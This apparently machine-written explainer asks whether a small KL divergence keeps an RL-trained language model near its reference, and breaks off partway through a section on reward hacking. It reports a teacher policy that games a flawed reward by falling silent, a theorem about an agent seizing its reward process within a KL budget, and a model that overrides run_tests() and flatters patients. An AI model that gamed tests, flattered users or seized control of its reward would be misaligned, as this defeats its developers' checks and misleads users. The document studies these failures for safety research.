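# Whether a small KL divergence keeps a language model's behavior close to its reference model

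## What a KL budget measures and what it guarantees

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of large language models use it to limit how much a model changes during reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more probable. Developers hope that a model whose output probabilities stay close to those of a familiar model will also behave much like it.

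A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and software draws the next token from that distribution. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule for choosing the next token a policy. The reference policy is a fixed model against which they measure how far the trained policy has moved. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), it is usually a model already tuned to follow instructions, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from the same training run.

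Designers keep the policy close to the reference model because the reward is only a proxy for what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model, trained on people's choices between responses to predict which response people would prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a program that checks something definite, such as the final answer to a math problem. With either reward, a policy that moves far enough from the reference model can produce text that scores well but helps nobody.

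In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave three purposes for the KL penalty they used to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The penalty was meant to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores were valid. It also helped define the style tasks, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the policy move further from the reference, it got higher reward but wrote less natural text.

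### From tokens to whole responses

Write π for the trained policy, π_ref for the reference policy, x for a prompt and y for a response. The KL divergence is the average, over responses that the trained policy itself writes, of a log ratio:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A response that has become e ≈ 2.72 times as probable as it was under the reference has a log ratio of 1 nat. The average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although it is sometimes called "KL distance", because its value can change if the two policies trade places.

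The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ Σ_t ln( π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ]

Here y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything the policy has written before it. If we hold y_<t fixed and average over y_t, each term becomes the KL divergence between two next-token distributions, which cannot be negative. The KL of a response is therefore the expected sum of its per-token KLs over text sampled from the trained policy. This sum doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so a nat from swapping one synonym for another counts the same as a nat from inserting "not".

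"The KL" of a training run can refer to several figures. Total KL covers a whole response, or a whole episode if the model acts over several turns. Per-token KL divides that total by the number of tokens, which can make a long response look closer to the reference than it is. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token reply has a total KL of 1 nat, and a 2,000-token chain of reasoning has a total of 20. The per-token figure also doesn't show how the change is distributed across tokens. A 200-token response with a total of 10 nats averages 0.05 nats per token whether every token shifted a little or a single token went from a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the reference to certainty.

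Optimization can push a model to concentrate its divergence in a few tokens. A lemma in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) concerns reasoning models that are rewarded when their answer matches the majority of their own sampled answers. The KL penalty adds up over all tokens, but the reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn the reward with a much smaller penalty by shifting the few answer tokens than by rewriting its reasoning. The proof compares penalties and does not measure a trained model, but the same comparison applies wherever the reward depends on a handful of tokens.

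KL also differs from prompt to prompt. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) note in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that researchers usually report the average over a set of prompts. A policy that differs from the reference by 20 nats on one prompt in a hundred, and not at all on the other ninety-nine, has an average KL of 0.2 nats.

Even that average can't be computed exactly, because there are too many possible responses to sum over. Training dashboards show an estimate instead, which is the mean log ratio over a sample of responses from the trained policy. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true value never is. Amini and colleagues replaced the sampled log ratio at each position with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, which doesn't change the expected value and never increases the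 variance. The estimates became much steadier on a GPT-2 model that they tuned toward positive movie reviews.

An accurate estimate of the KL divergence can still make a faulty penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two common estimators, each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss, which the training algorithm minimizes. In training on freshly sampled responses, only the plain log ratio in the reward pushed the model's parameters in the correct direction on average. The same log ratio in the loss has an expected gradient of zero, so on average it doesn't pull the model toward the reference, however large the penalty's coefficient. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, puts a different expression in the loss. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the pull of this expression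 levels off once a response has become much more probable than under the reference, while the pull of the true KL would keep growing. Two runs with the same nominal penalty can therefore restrain the policy by quite different amounts. When Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on math problems, the correct gradient also gave better results, both on math and on science questions outside the training task.

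### The penalty and its optimum

The standard objective subtracts the KL from the reward:

maximize E_{y∼π} [ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β is the price of one nat in units of reward. Lambert derives the best policy in a few steps. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of ln(π/π_ref) − r/β. The reward term can move inside the logarithm as a factor exp(r/β) on the reference probability. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, makes the product a proper probability distribution. What is left to minimize is the KL between π and that distribution, minus a constant, and a KL is smallest when the two distributions coincide:

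π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is the reference distribution reweighted by reward. Two responses with equal reward keep the relative frequencies they had before training. If one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of exp(1/β), where β is the KL coefficient. That factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 485 million at β = 0.05, so a coefficient that looks strict may permit large changes in behavior. Suppose the reward is 1 for some behavior and 0 otherwise, and the behavior has probability p under the reference. Making it certain raises the expected reward by at most one point and incurs a KL penalty of β·ln(1/p). The gain exceeds the penalty for roughly any p above exp(−1/β).

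β sets the penalty per nat of KL, while a KL budget limits the KL itself. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. For some experiments, they instead set a target KL and used a controller that raised β when the measured KL was above the target and lowered β when it was below. In one experiment, the target was 8 nats for 24-token continuations, an average of a third of a nat per token.

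Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested how closely real training follows the formula, using categories of response because they are few enough to count. They trained the model Qwen3.5-9B to choose the next safety test from 8 options and, in a second task, the next checkpoint in a physics problem from 12. After they fitted the strength of the penalty, the formula used the frequencies before training to predict the change in each choice's probability, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89. The fitted strength was 3 to 3.5 times the nominal value because a finite number of updates stops short of the optimum.

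Their setup also shows how a KL budget can fail to limit drift from the original model. They replaced the reference with the current model after every round, so the reweightings compounded. In the ideal case, a coefficient of 0.375 per round acts after eight rounds like a coefficient of 0.047 relative to the original model. ProRL, a method that Liu and colleagues discuss, also resets its reference occasionally. Each reset returns the measured KL to zero, so the KL from the latest reference no longer bounds the KL from the first.

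Models trained on verifiable rewards also depart from the formula by producing less varied answers. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that, at the optimum, there is no incentive to change the ratio between two correct answers. The KL penalty offers weak protection against this loss of variety. It applies to the policy as a whole, and *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that it does not distinguish a rise in the total probability of correct answers from a reshuffling among them. According to *ARMOR* (2026), KL in this direction penalizes only text that is unlikely under the reference and never the loss of valid text that the reference would have produced. That is slightly too strong, since the lost probability must move to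 other text, where the penalty counts the increase. But the penalty is small. A policy that drops half of the reference's responses, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

### What a budget rules out

The same arithmetic gives the guarantee. Take any event that one can decide by reading the response, for instance that it recommends a particular drug. Let p be its probability under the reference and q its probability under the trained policy. The total KL then splits exactly into four parts, a decomposition that *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses in a proof:

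KL(π ‖ π_ref) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) + q · KL_in + (1−q) · KL_out

KL_in compares the two policies on responses in which the event occurs, and KL_out compares them on the remaining responses. Neither can be negative, so dropping both leaves a bound:

q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the bound to a model's success rate on math problems, but the bound holds for every event at once, including events nobody monitored. It also holds when averaged over prompts, provided that p and q are rates across all prompts.

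When q = 1, the left side becomes ln(1/p). This is the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can make the event certain, and the reference conditioned on the event achieves it. Conditioning makes every response that contains the event 1/p times as probable, so the log ratio for each of these responses is ln(1/p), and it gives all other responses probability zero. One could build this policy without training by sampling from the reference and discarding responses until the event occurs. The remaining responses are the reference's own text, and their relative frequencies are unchanged. A reader who saw only one of them could not tell it from one of the reference's rarer outputs.

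For several total KL budgets, the table lists the lowest base rate that a policy can raise to 100% of responses and the lowest it can raise to 50%.

| Budget (total KL) | Lowest base rate that can become certain | Lowest base rate that can reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 37% | 3.5% |
| 5 nats | 0.67% (1 in 148) | 1 in 88,000 |
| 10 nats | about 1 in 22,000 | about 1 in 1.9 billion |
| 20 nats | about 1 in 500 million | about 1 in 10^18 |

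With the 2019 experiment's budget of 8 nats, a policy could always produce a behavior that the reference model produced once in 3,000 continuations. A chatbot has also learned to say nothing within a larger budget of 10 to 20 nats. Making a rare behavior certain requires little KL divergence because KL depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. If the behavior is ten times rarer under the reference model, making it certain requires only 2.3 more nats. The chi-squared divergence required would be about ten times larger, because it depends on the ratio itself.

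Small budgets do constrain behavior. Pinsker's inequality, which follows from the bound, limits the change in any event's probability to √(KL/2). A total KL of 0.02 nats therefore keeps every behavior within 10 percentage points of its base rate. Keeping every behavior within one point would require a budget of 0.0002 nats, and at 2 nats or more the inequality allows any change. The full bound is tighter for rare events. With 0.1 nats, an event with a base rate of one in a million can rise to at most about 1.2% of responses, a 12,000-fold increase.

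If the reference model gives an event probability zero, any policy that gives it positive probability has infinite KL, so the event stays impossible under any finite budget, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. This rules out very little for language models, because their usual output layer gives every token some positive probability, so nearly any text has a nonzero probability, however small.

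The bound also doesn't account for how much an event matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, some policies can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the paper proves that limiting KL is enough to guarantee good outcomes.

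### Two positions on what closeness buys

As of 2026, practitioners differ on whether to penalize KL divergence from a reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this penalty as the most popular way to restrain training and says most RLHF implementations use it. But many recipes for reasoning models and agents omit it. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists GLM-5, the Kimi models from K2 to K3, and the terminal agent TMax among those without a KL penalty. The open-source library open-instruct keeps the penalty, with a fixed coefficient β of 0.05.

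*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, sets out the disagreement over what a KL penalty achieves. The opening post imagines a device that brings about a stated outcome by any available route. Asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building, it blows up the building. The poster observes that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found solutions of this kind, while language models seldom do. One possible explanation is that modern training methods shift probability among actions as little as they can. A model that has learned to carry people out through the front door will then rarely try explosives, even if explosives would score well, unless similar strategies have already worked for it. On this view, staying close in KL keeps behavior familiar, though the poster claims only that it makes such strategies less likely. The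 poster adds that a better target would be a small change in outcomes, which is close to what researchers attempt with occupancy measures, the distributions of states that a policy visits.

Much of the poster's evidence concerns limits on a single update, which are weaker than a budget. Algorithms such as PPO restrict how far each step may move from the policy just before it. For this reason, a commenter on the Alignment Forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* expects that a well-tuned PPO can do without the KL penalty, at least while training changes the policy only a little. But small steps can add up over thousands of updates, so capping the total distance requires a limit on the KL from a fixed reference.

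The reply to the LessWrong post takes the opposite position, based on its writer's intuition that the penalty works mostly sentence by sentence. On this view, the penalty prevents gibberish and, if strong enough, forces natural English, but does little to regulate long-term plans or preferences. Blatant reward hacking (gaining reward without serving the designers' purpose) remains possible, and the model will lead up to it in well-written paragraphs. The conditioned policy shows that this can happen, because it keeps the reference model's prose while behaving as the event specifies.

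Neither writer offers measurements, and both views are consistent with the bound. They differ on how often the reference model would carry out the unwanted plan. If it does so in one response out of a hundred, making the plan certain requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, which is within a budget of 5. If it does so once in a billion responses, making the plan certain requires 20.7 nats, and a budget of 10 limits the plan to about half of all responses.

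## A chatbot that learned to say nothing on a budget of 10 to 20 nats

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied whether a KL budget rules out unwanted plans. In their experiment, a policy with a flawed reward and a strict budget for the whole episode found a bad strategy that stayed within the budget. They also proved that a KL budget measured from an idealized imitator of a trusted person will always permit such strategies in new situations.

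### The experiment

The experiment used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text. It played both parts in a written conversation between a teacher and a student. The unmodified model, which was also the reference policy, wrote the student's lines, and the policy in training wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that rating as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

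Because the ratings add up over the episode, this reward can favor many short exchanges over a few warm ones, even though it looks sensible for ordinary conversations, where a kind teacher should have happier students. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Thirty empty replies would therefore earn 15 points, more than the 9 points from ten cheerful replies rated 0.9 each.

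Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token but could not find a coefficient that worked. When the coefficient was low, the penalty became negligible as soon as the policy found a high-reward strategy. When it was high enough to prevent that, the policy never learned anything useful. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a model that had learned to exploit its grader. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

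They therefore built the budget into the policy. At every token, the policy outputs a distribution over next tokens and the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The software mixes this distribution with the reference model's so that the KL divergence from the reference equals the chosen amount. It then samples a token from the mixture and subtracts from the budget the log of the ratio of that token's probability under the mixture to its probability under the reference. The budget rose gradually from zero to 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training. The trainable part of the policy was a single layer that took Mixtral's internal activations as input and adjusted its token probabilities.

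Cohen and colleagues did three training runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat policies because it collected much less reward than the others. That choice suits a study of what a competent optimizer can do within a budget, but one run in seven fell short of the reported result.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the transcript became a list of empty turns. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fits more turns, and so more rewards, into 256 tokens. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the policy to change the spacing or guarantee silence. It still used almost the entire budget to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

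Cohen and colleagues showed GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, pairs of transcripts and asked it which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The margins of error were between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | First policy judged better | First policy judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
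| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

No people rated the transcripts, and GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards. This hardly matters for the 20-nat policy, since few readers would prefer a teacher who never speaks. The 10-nat policy still wrote some replies, so its rating depends more on the judge.

### Why silence cost so little

The KL at each token depends on what the transcript already contains. A model trained to predict text continues patterns, so after a few empty replies it assigns a high probability to another one. Most of the KL from staying silent therefore comes at the start.

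Suppose the reference model gives the first empty reply a probability of 1 in 1,000, the second 1 in 10 and the third 1 in 2. Making these three replies certain adds 6.9, 2.3 and 0.7 nats of KL divergence, or 9.9 in total. If every later empty reply has a probability of 99%, thirty more add only 0.3 nats. If all 33 had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the total would be 228 nats, far above either budget. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured the KL divergence of the empty responses, with a large share of the total coming from the first few.

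They also retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets. Empty responses were about as frequent as before with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, even though the average KL per token was halved. Once the policy has switched to silence, staying silent adds almost no KL, and a longer episode leaves more of the transcript after the switch.

Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider total KL. A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and a budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.04 nats per token, but only the larger budget was enough for the chatbot to learn to say nothing. The per-token average hides this difference. Limiting the total doesn't remove the problem, though, because useful training may require a little KL at every step of a long task, and a total budget large enough for that will also allow an early switch to some simple, bad pattern.

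### The gap between an imitator and a trusted person

By the bound in the previous section, 20 nats can make silence certain only if the reference gave it a probability of at least about 1 in 500 million, so the budget limited the chatbot as the bound guarantees. Cohen and colleagues question whether the reference was a good stand-in for the people whose conversations it had learned to predict.

They doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If so, they argue, the 10-nat policy is more than 10 nats from human behavior, although it is within 10 nats of the model. They did not examine the training data, so this rate is a guess. The conclusion also requires nearly all of the policy's episodes to contain such a run of silences. If only half did, the human rate would have to be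 below about 1 in 1.9 billion for the conclusion to hold.

The underlying point does not depend on these numbers. KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. In Cohen and colleagues' proof, a trusted person never takes some action, while an imitator takes it with a small probability. If that probability is 1 in 200, the KL from the person to the imitator is only 0.005 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has a KL of zero from it, but its KL from the person is infinite because it sometimes does what the person never does.

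Training a model to predict human text minimizes the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, which is the wrong direction for this purpose. This divergence becomes large if the model gives too little probability to things people do, but it barely changes if the model gives a little probability to things people never do. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions common. In the example, making the action certain requires 5.3 nats.

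The size of this gap depends on the reference model. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models were KL-regularized to a purely predictive base model. Many recipes now omit the penalty, and the rest usually measure it from a model already tuned to follow instructions. Such a model may give a silent teacher a much lower probability than Mixtral's base version did. No other group seems to have repeated the experiment with an instruction-tuned model as the reference.

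### A theorem about novel situations

Cohen and colleagues argue that even an ideal imitator would leave the problem in place. Their ideal is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that no computer can run exactly. It considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more. Programs that predict the data well gain weight, and the method's forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

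The theorem also uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Let ξ be the ideal imitator, which has watched trusted people act, and let U be the utility function that the trained policy maximizes. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time in the history h. Let v be any target below the highest expected utility that a policy could reach from that point. Then some policy π exceeds the target, and its remaining lifetime KL from the imitator satisfies

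KL(π ‖ ξ) < Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) + d

After an unprecedented event, a nearly optimal policy is within a KL budget that depends only on how simple the goal and the event are. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The third term is a number that determines when the search stops, and one can often choose v to make this number simple. Cohen and colleagues divide Δ by log 2 where their proof supports multiplying by it. With natural logarithms, their version is about twice as large and also true.

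The proof builds the policy and then shows that the imitator already gives it some weight:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with expected utility above v. It needs descriptions of U and of the stopping number.
2. Take any program that the imitator considers as a model of the trusted people. Make a second version that behaves identically until E happens and then follows the policy from step 1. The additions take at most Δ bits.
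3. Because the second version is at most Δ bits longer, its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
4. Until E happens, the two versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favor one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays the same.
5. Every program has such a modified version, so together the modified versions hold at least a share of 2^−Δ of the total weight when E occurs.
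6. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the nearly optimal policy gives it. The log ratio is at most Δ · ln 2 for the entire sequence, however long it is.

Step 6 is the theoretical counterpart of the switch to silence. Switching to a new behavior adds to the policy's KL once, and the amount does not grow with how long the policy continues that behavior. The policy can also imitate the reference until a suitable event occurs, which uses no KL, and still have its whole budget available afterwards.

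Cohen and colleagues are most concerned about an agent that acts in the real world and receives its reward through a physical process. If the surest way to high reward is to seize control of that process, a nearly optimal policy will do so. The theorem implies that this policy can stay within the KL budget even if the people it was meant to resemble would never act that way.

### Why more imitation data helps so slowly

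The amount of human data affects the bound only through K(E), because the more data an imitator has seen, the fewer simple events remain unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event of your past month with that of your second month of life. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

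In the proof, the event is reaching step 2^n, which has never happened before and which a program can specify by giving n. After a million steps, the next power of two has n = 20, and after a trillion steps, it has n = 40. Writing 40 in binary takes one more bit than writing 20, so a million times as much experience raises the bound by about 0.7 nats. The agent has to wait for the event at most until its history has doubled in length.

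The argument is weaker for real language models, which do not treat the step count as an event in this way. Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars as a practical analogue, since the cars still encounter unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### How far the evidence supports the theorem

The theorem's bound is much looser than the budgets in the experiment. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, or less than four bytes of code. A search procedure with Bayes' rule would need far more than that in any ordinary programming language, so the theorem does not show that a 20-nat budget is unsafe. The theorem matters more for long-lived agents. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent that produces a million tokens has a total KL of 10,000 nats, or about 1,800 bytes, and such a program could plausibly fit in that space.

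The experiment also leaves out some of the theorem's steps. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify that nearly optimal policies are simple. Silence was simple and probably close to optimal for this reward, but being optimal is not what made it simple. With another reward, the best policy might be complicated and therefore require a larger KL divergence. The policy also switched near the start of an ordinary conversation, not after an unprecedented event.

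The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a good text predictor gave a simple, unhelpful pattern enough probability for reinforcement learning to find and amplify it with 20 nats of KL divergence. Extending the argument from Solomonoff induction to neural networks relies on a claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. If he is right, the problem could persist as predictors improve. The result could also reflect a weakness of a 2023 base model that a better one might not share, and a single experiment on one model is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

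In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter compared the result to adversarial examples in image recognition, where an attacker looks for a small change to a picture that greatly changes the classifier's output. In this comparison, the faulty reward takes the place of the classifier, and the KL budget limits the size of the change. Methods that examine an image at several scales have helped against such attacks, so the commenter suggested applying a KL penalty to summaries of a response as well as to its tokens. Once a pattern of empty turns has begun, each token looks unremarkable, but a summary of the transcript would be strange. The commenter says someone would have to test whether a strange summary also gets a low probability.

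### Why not total variation distance

Despite these results, Cohen and colleagues favor KL over total variation distance, another common measure. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one set of outcomes. They prove that under a limit on this distance, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected utility. This holds even if the reference policy is the trusted person rather than an imitation of them.

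This is because moving a given amount of probability adds the same total variation distance whichever outcome receives it. If a policy had raised the probability of a suboptimal action, moving a little of that probability to an optimal action would raise the expected utility without increasing the distance, so the original policy was not the best one. A total variation limit of 0.05 would let a policy take the action with the highest reward 5% of the time, even if the trusted person would never take it. Any finite limit on KL divergence would rule out such an action.

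That advantage shrinks when the reference is a language model, because a language model gives almost every output some probability. If the reference takes a dangerous action once in a billion episodes, a policy can raise the rate to 5% with a KL divergence of 0.84 nats. Cohen and colleagues also write that "other metrics behave much worse", but they prove this only for total variation, and chi-squared divergence penalizes making rare actions more common more heavily than KL does.

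### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to keep KL and replace the reference. It comes from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. A Bayesian imitator averages the forecasts of all its models of the trusted person, called the demonstrator. The pessimistic imitator takes the lowest forecast among the plausible ones:

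ν_α(a | h) = min over ν in the top set of ν(a | h)

Here a is an action, h is the history and ν is a model of the demonstrator. A model belongs to the top set if its current weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as probable as itself. If three models in the top set give an action probabilities of 3%, 1% and zero, a Bayesian imitator gives it a positive probability, which an optimizer can amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero probability, so an optimizer with any finite KL budget must do the same.

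When the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

The guarantee has two parts. If the true model of the demonstrator is among the candidates, and α is less than δ times its starting weight, then it stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A smaller reference probability means a larger log ratio, so for every policy π

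KL(π ‖ ν_α) ≥ KL(π ‖ demonstrator)

Any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person. An ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee this, because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". A policy can still amplify the person's own rare behavior, though this uses as much of the KL budget as usual.

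Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator without reinforcement learning in a small simulation. It took over restaurant recommendations from a travel agent whose clients quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It considered about half a million models of the agent. At one point, the plausible models' probabilities for a particular recommendation ranged from 11% to 44%, and the imitator used 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

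Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also proved that the probability of asking falls toward zero over time, because the sum of its cubes over all steps is finite. But their bound on that sum contains the factor 1/α³, which is 10^42 for the simulation's value of α, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how soon the requests become rare. The method also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidate models, which they concede is often unrealistic, and someone has to choose α without knowing the true model's starting weight.

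A learner seems to need some help to avoid catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, a learner must either keep asking a mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The rate of asking can fall to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent follows a simpler rule than the pessimistic imitator's. It acts alone in states similar to those it has already asked about and asks in all others.

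The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute an approximation of the pessimistic imitator for a large language model. Cohen and colleagues therefore could not test it in their teacher experiment. They suggest that a collection of separately trained models might stand in for the top set, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because all the models might overlook the same explanation of the demonstrator's behavior.

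*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that can run on existing models. It draws a response from one of several models at random and tends to reject it if other models assign it a much lower probability. After a set number of rejections, R, it gives no answer. The risk of an unsafe response is at most R times the average risk of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which models those are. In a test with three image sources, one of which hid a credit card number in every image, the method returned no such image for any of 30 prompts. With R = 1 it gave no answer for 37% of the prompts, and with R = 4 it always answered. The method is harder to apply to long texts because the overlap between two language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the response. Kalai and colleagues used the method to select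 outputs and did not try it as a reference for reinforcement learning.

A remedy based on imitation may also limit a system's abilities too much. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you could not do yourself. Another replied that reward is also hard to extend to unfamiliar situations, so imitation may be no more limited. The first answered that people can recognize a cured disease or a won chess game without being able to produce the steps that led there. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe, but say that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves. Two of them have since worked on a design that avoids this kind of training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI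 Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that only estimates probabilities, never receives rewards for the effects of its answers, and withholds an answer when the predicted harm is too high.

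## Overwriting tests and agreeing with patients under a KL penalty

Cohen and colleagues gave their teacher an obviously flawed reward and held it to a strict KL budget for each episode. Developers who penalize KL usually fix a coefficient β instead, and they train on more ordinary tasks such as programming, where passing the tests is a reasonable sign of success. Wong, Engels and Nanda (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026) trained a small model this way on three tasks with loopholes. With β = 0.001, the model learned to exploit the loopholes in all three tasks.

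Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, which answered without writing out any reasoning first. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each training step used 16 responses to each of 16 prompts. They ran every condition ten times with different random seeds. They did not prompt the model to cheat or show it examples of cheating beforehand.

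### Three tasks with loopholes

The coding task uses medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and 3 more if it passes all the tests. According to the prompt, a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the model's code defines its own `run_tests()`, that definition replaces the real tests. A wrong program can then earn the full 3.5 points if its `run_tests()` returns without checking anything.

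On the standard set of problems, exploits came to outnumber correct solutions in all ten runs. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), an earlier post on the same task, gives average rates over three runs. The untrained model replaced or tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its responses. After 200 training steps, 79% of responses to new problems failed the real tests but passed the model's own. Another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the tests. Some of the replacement functions returned immediately, some checked only the examples in the problem statement, and some printed results without comparing them to anything.

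Learning the exploit made the model worse at real programming. The untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems, and training without the loophole raised this figure considerably. In runs with the loophole, Wong and colleagues found that accuracy dropped after the model discovered the exploit, and dropped further when the training problems were harder.

In the medical task, the model answers questions that patients posted on a health website. A larger model compares each answer with a physician's, and a match earns 1 point. Wong and colleagues added a leading question to each training prompt, such as whether smoking strengthens the gums. Half of these questions suggest a correct diagnosis and half a wrong one. An answer that contradicts the physician but agrees with the patient earns 0.5 points, which imitates a judge biased toward pleasing answers.

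Agreeing with the patient is a good strategy for a model with limited medical knowledge, although Wong and colleagues describe it as suboptimal because a correct answer always earns more than a sycophantic one. Always agreeing earns 1 point when the patient is right and 0.5 when the patient is wrong, or 0.75 on average. When the patient is wrong, ignoring the suggestion does better only if the model would be right more than half the time, but the untrained model was right on about a quarter of the training questions.

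The untrained model already agreed with some wrong suggestions. After training with the loophole, it did so about 23 percentage points more often than after training without it. It also wrote "You're absolutely right" more often, dwelt on patients' worries, overstated how serious their conditions were, and mentioned the correct diagnosis only as an unlikely alternative, although no part of the reward was for such language. When Wong and colleagues removed the extra sycophancy with their best monitor, accuracy on questions without a patient's suggestion stayed the same, so a developer who tested the model only on such questions would not have noticed the problem.

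The third task, writing a one-paragraph biography of a famous person, has the most complete figures. The reward is the sum of scores for detail, correctness and quality, each between 0 and 1, with detail counted twice. The double weight is a loophole because the detail score measures how many factual claims the paragraph makes, whether true or false.

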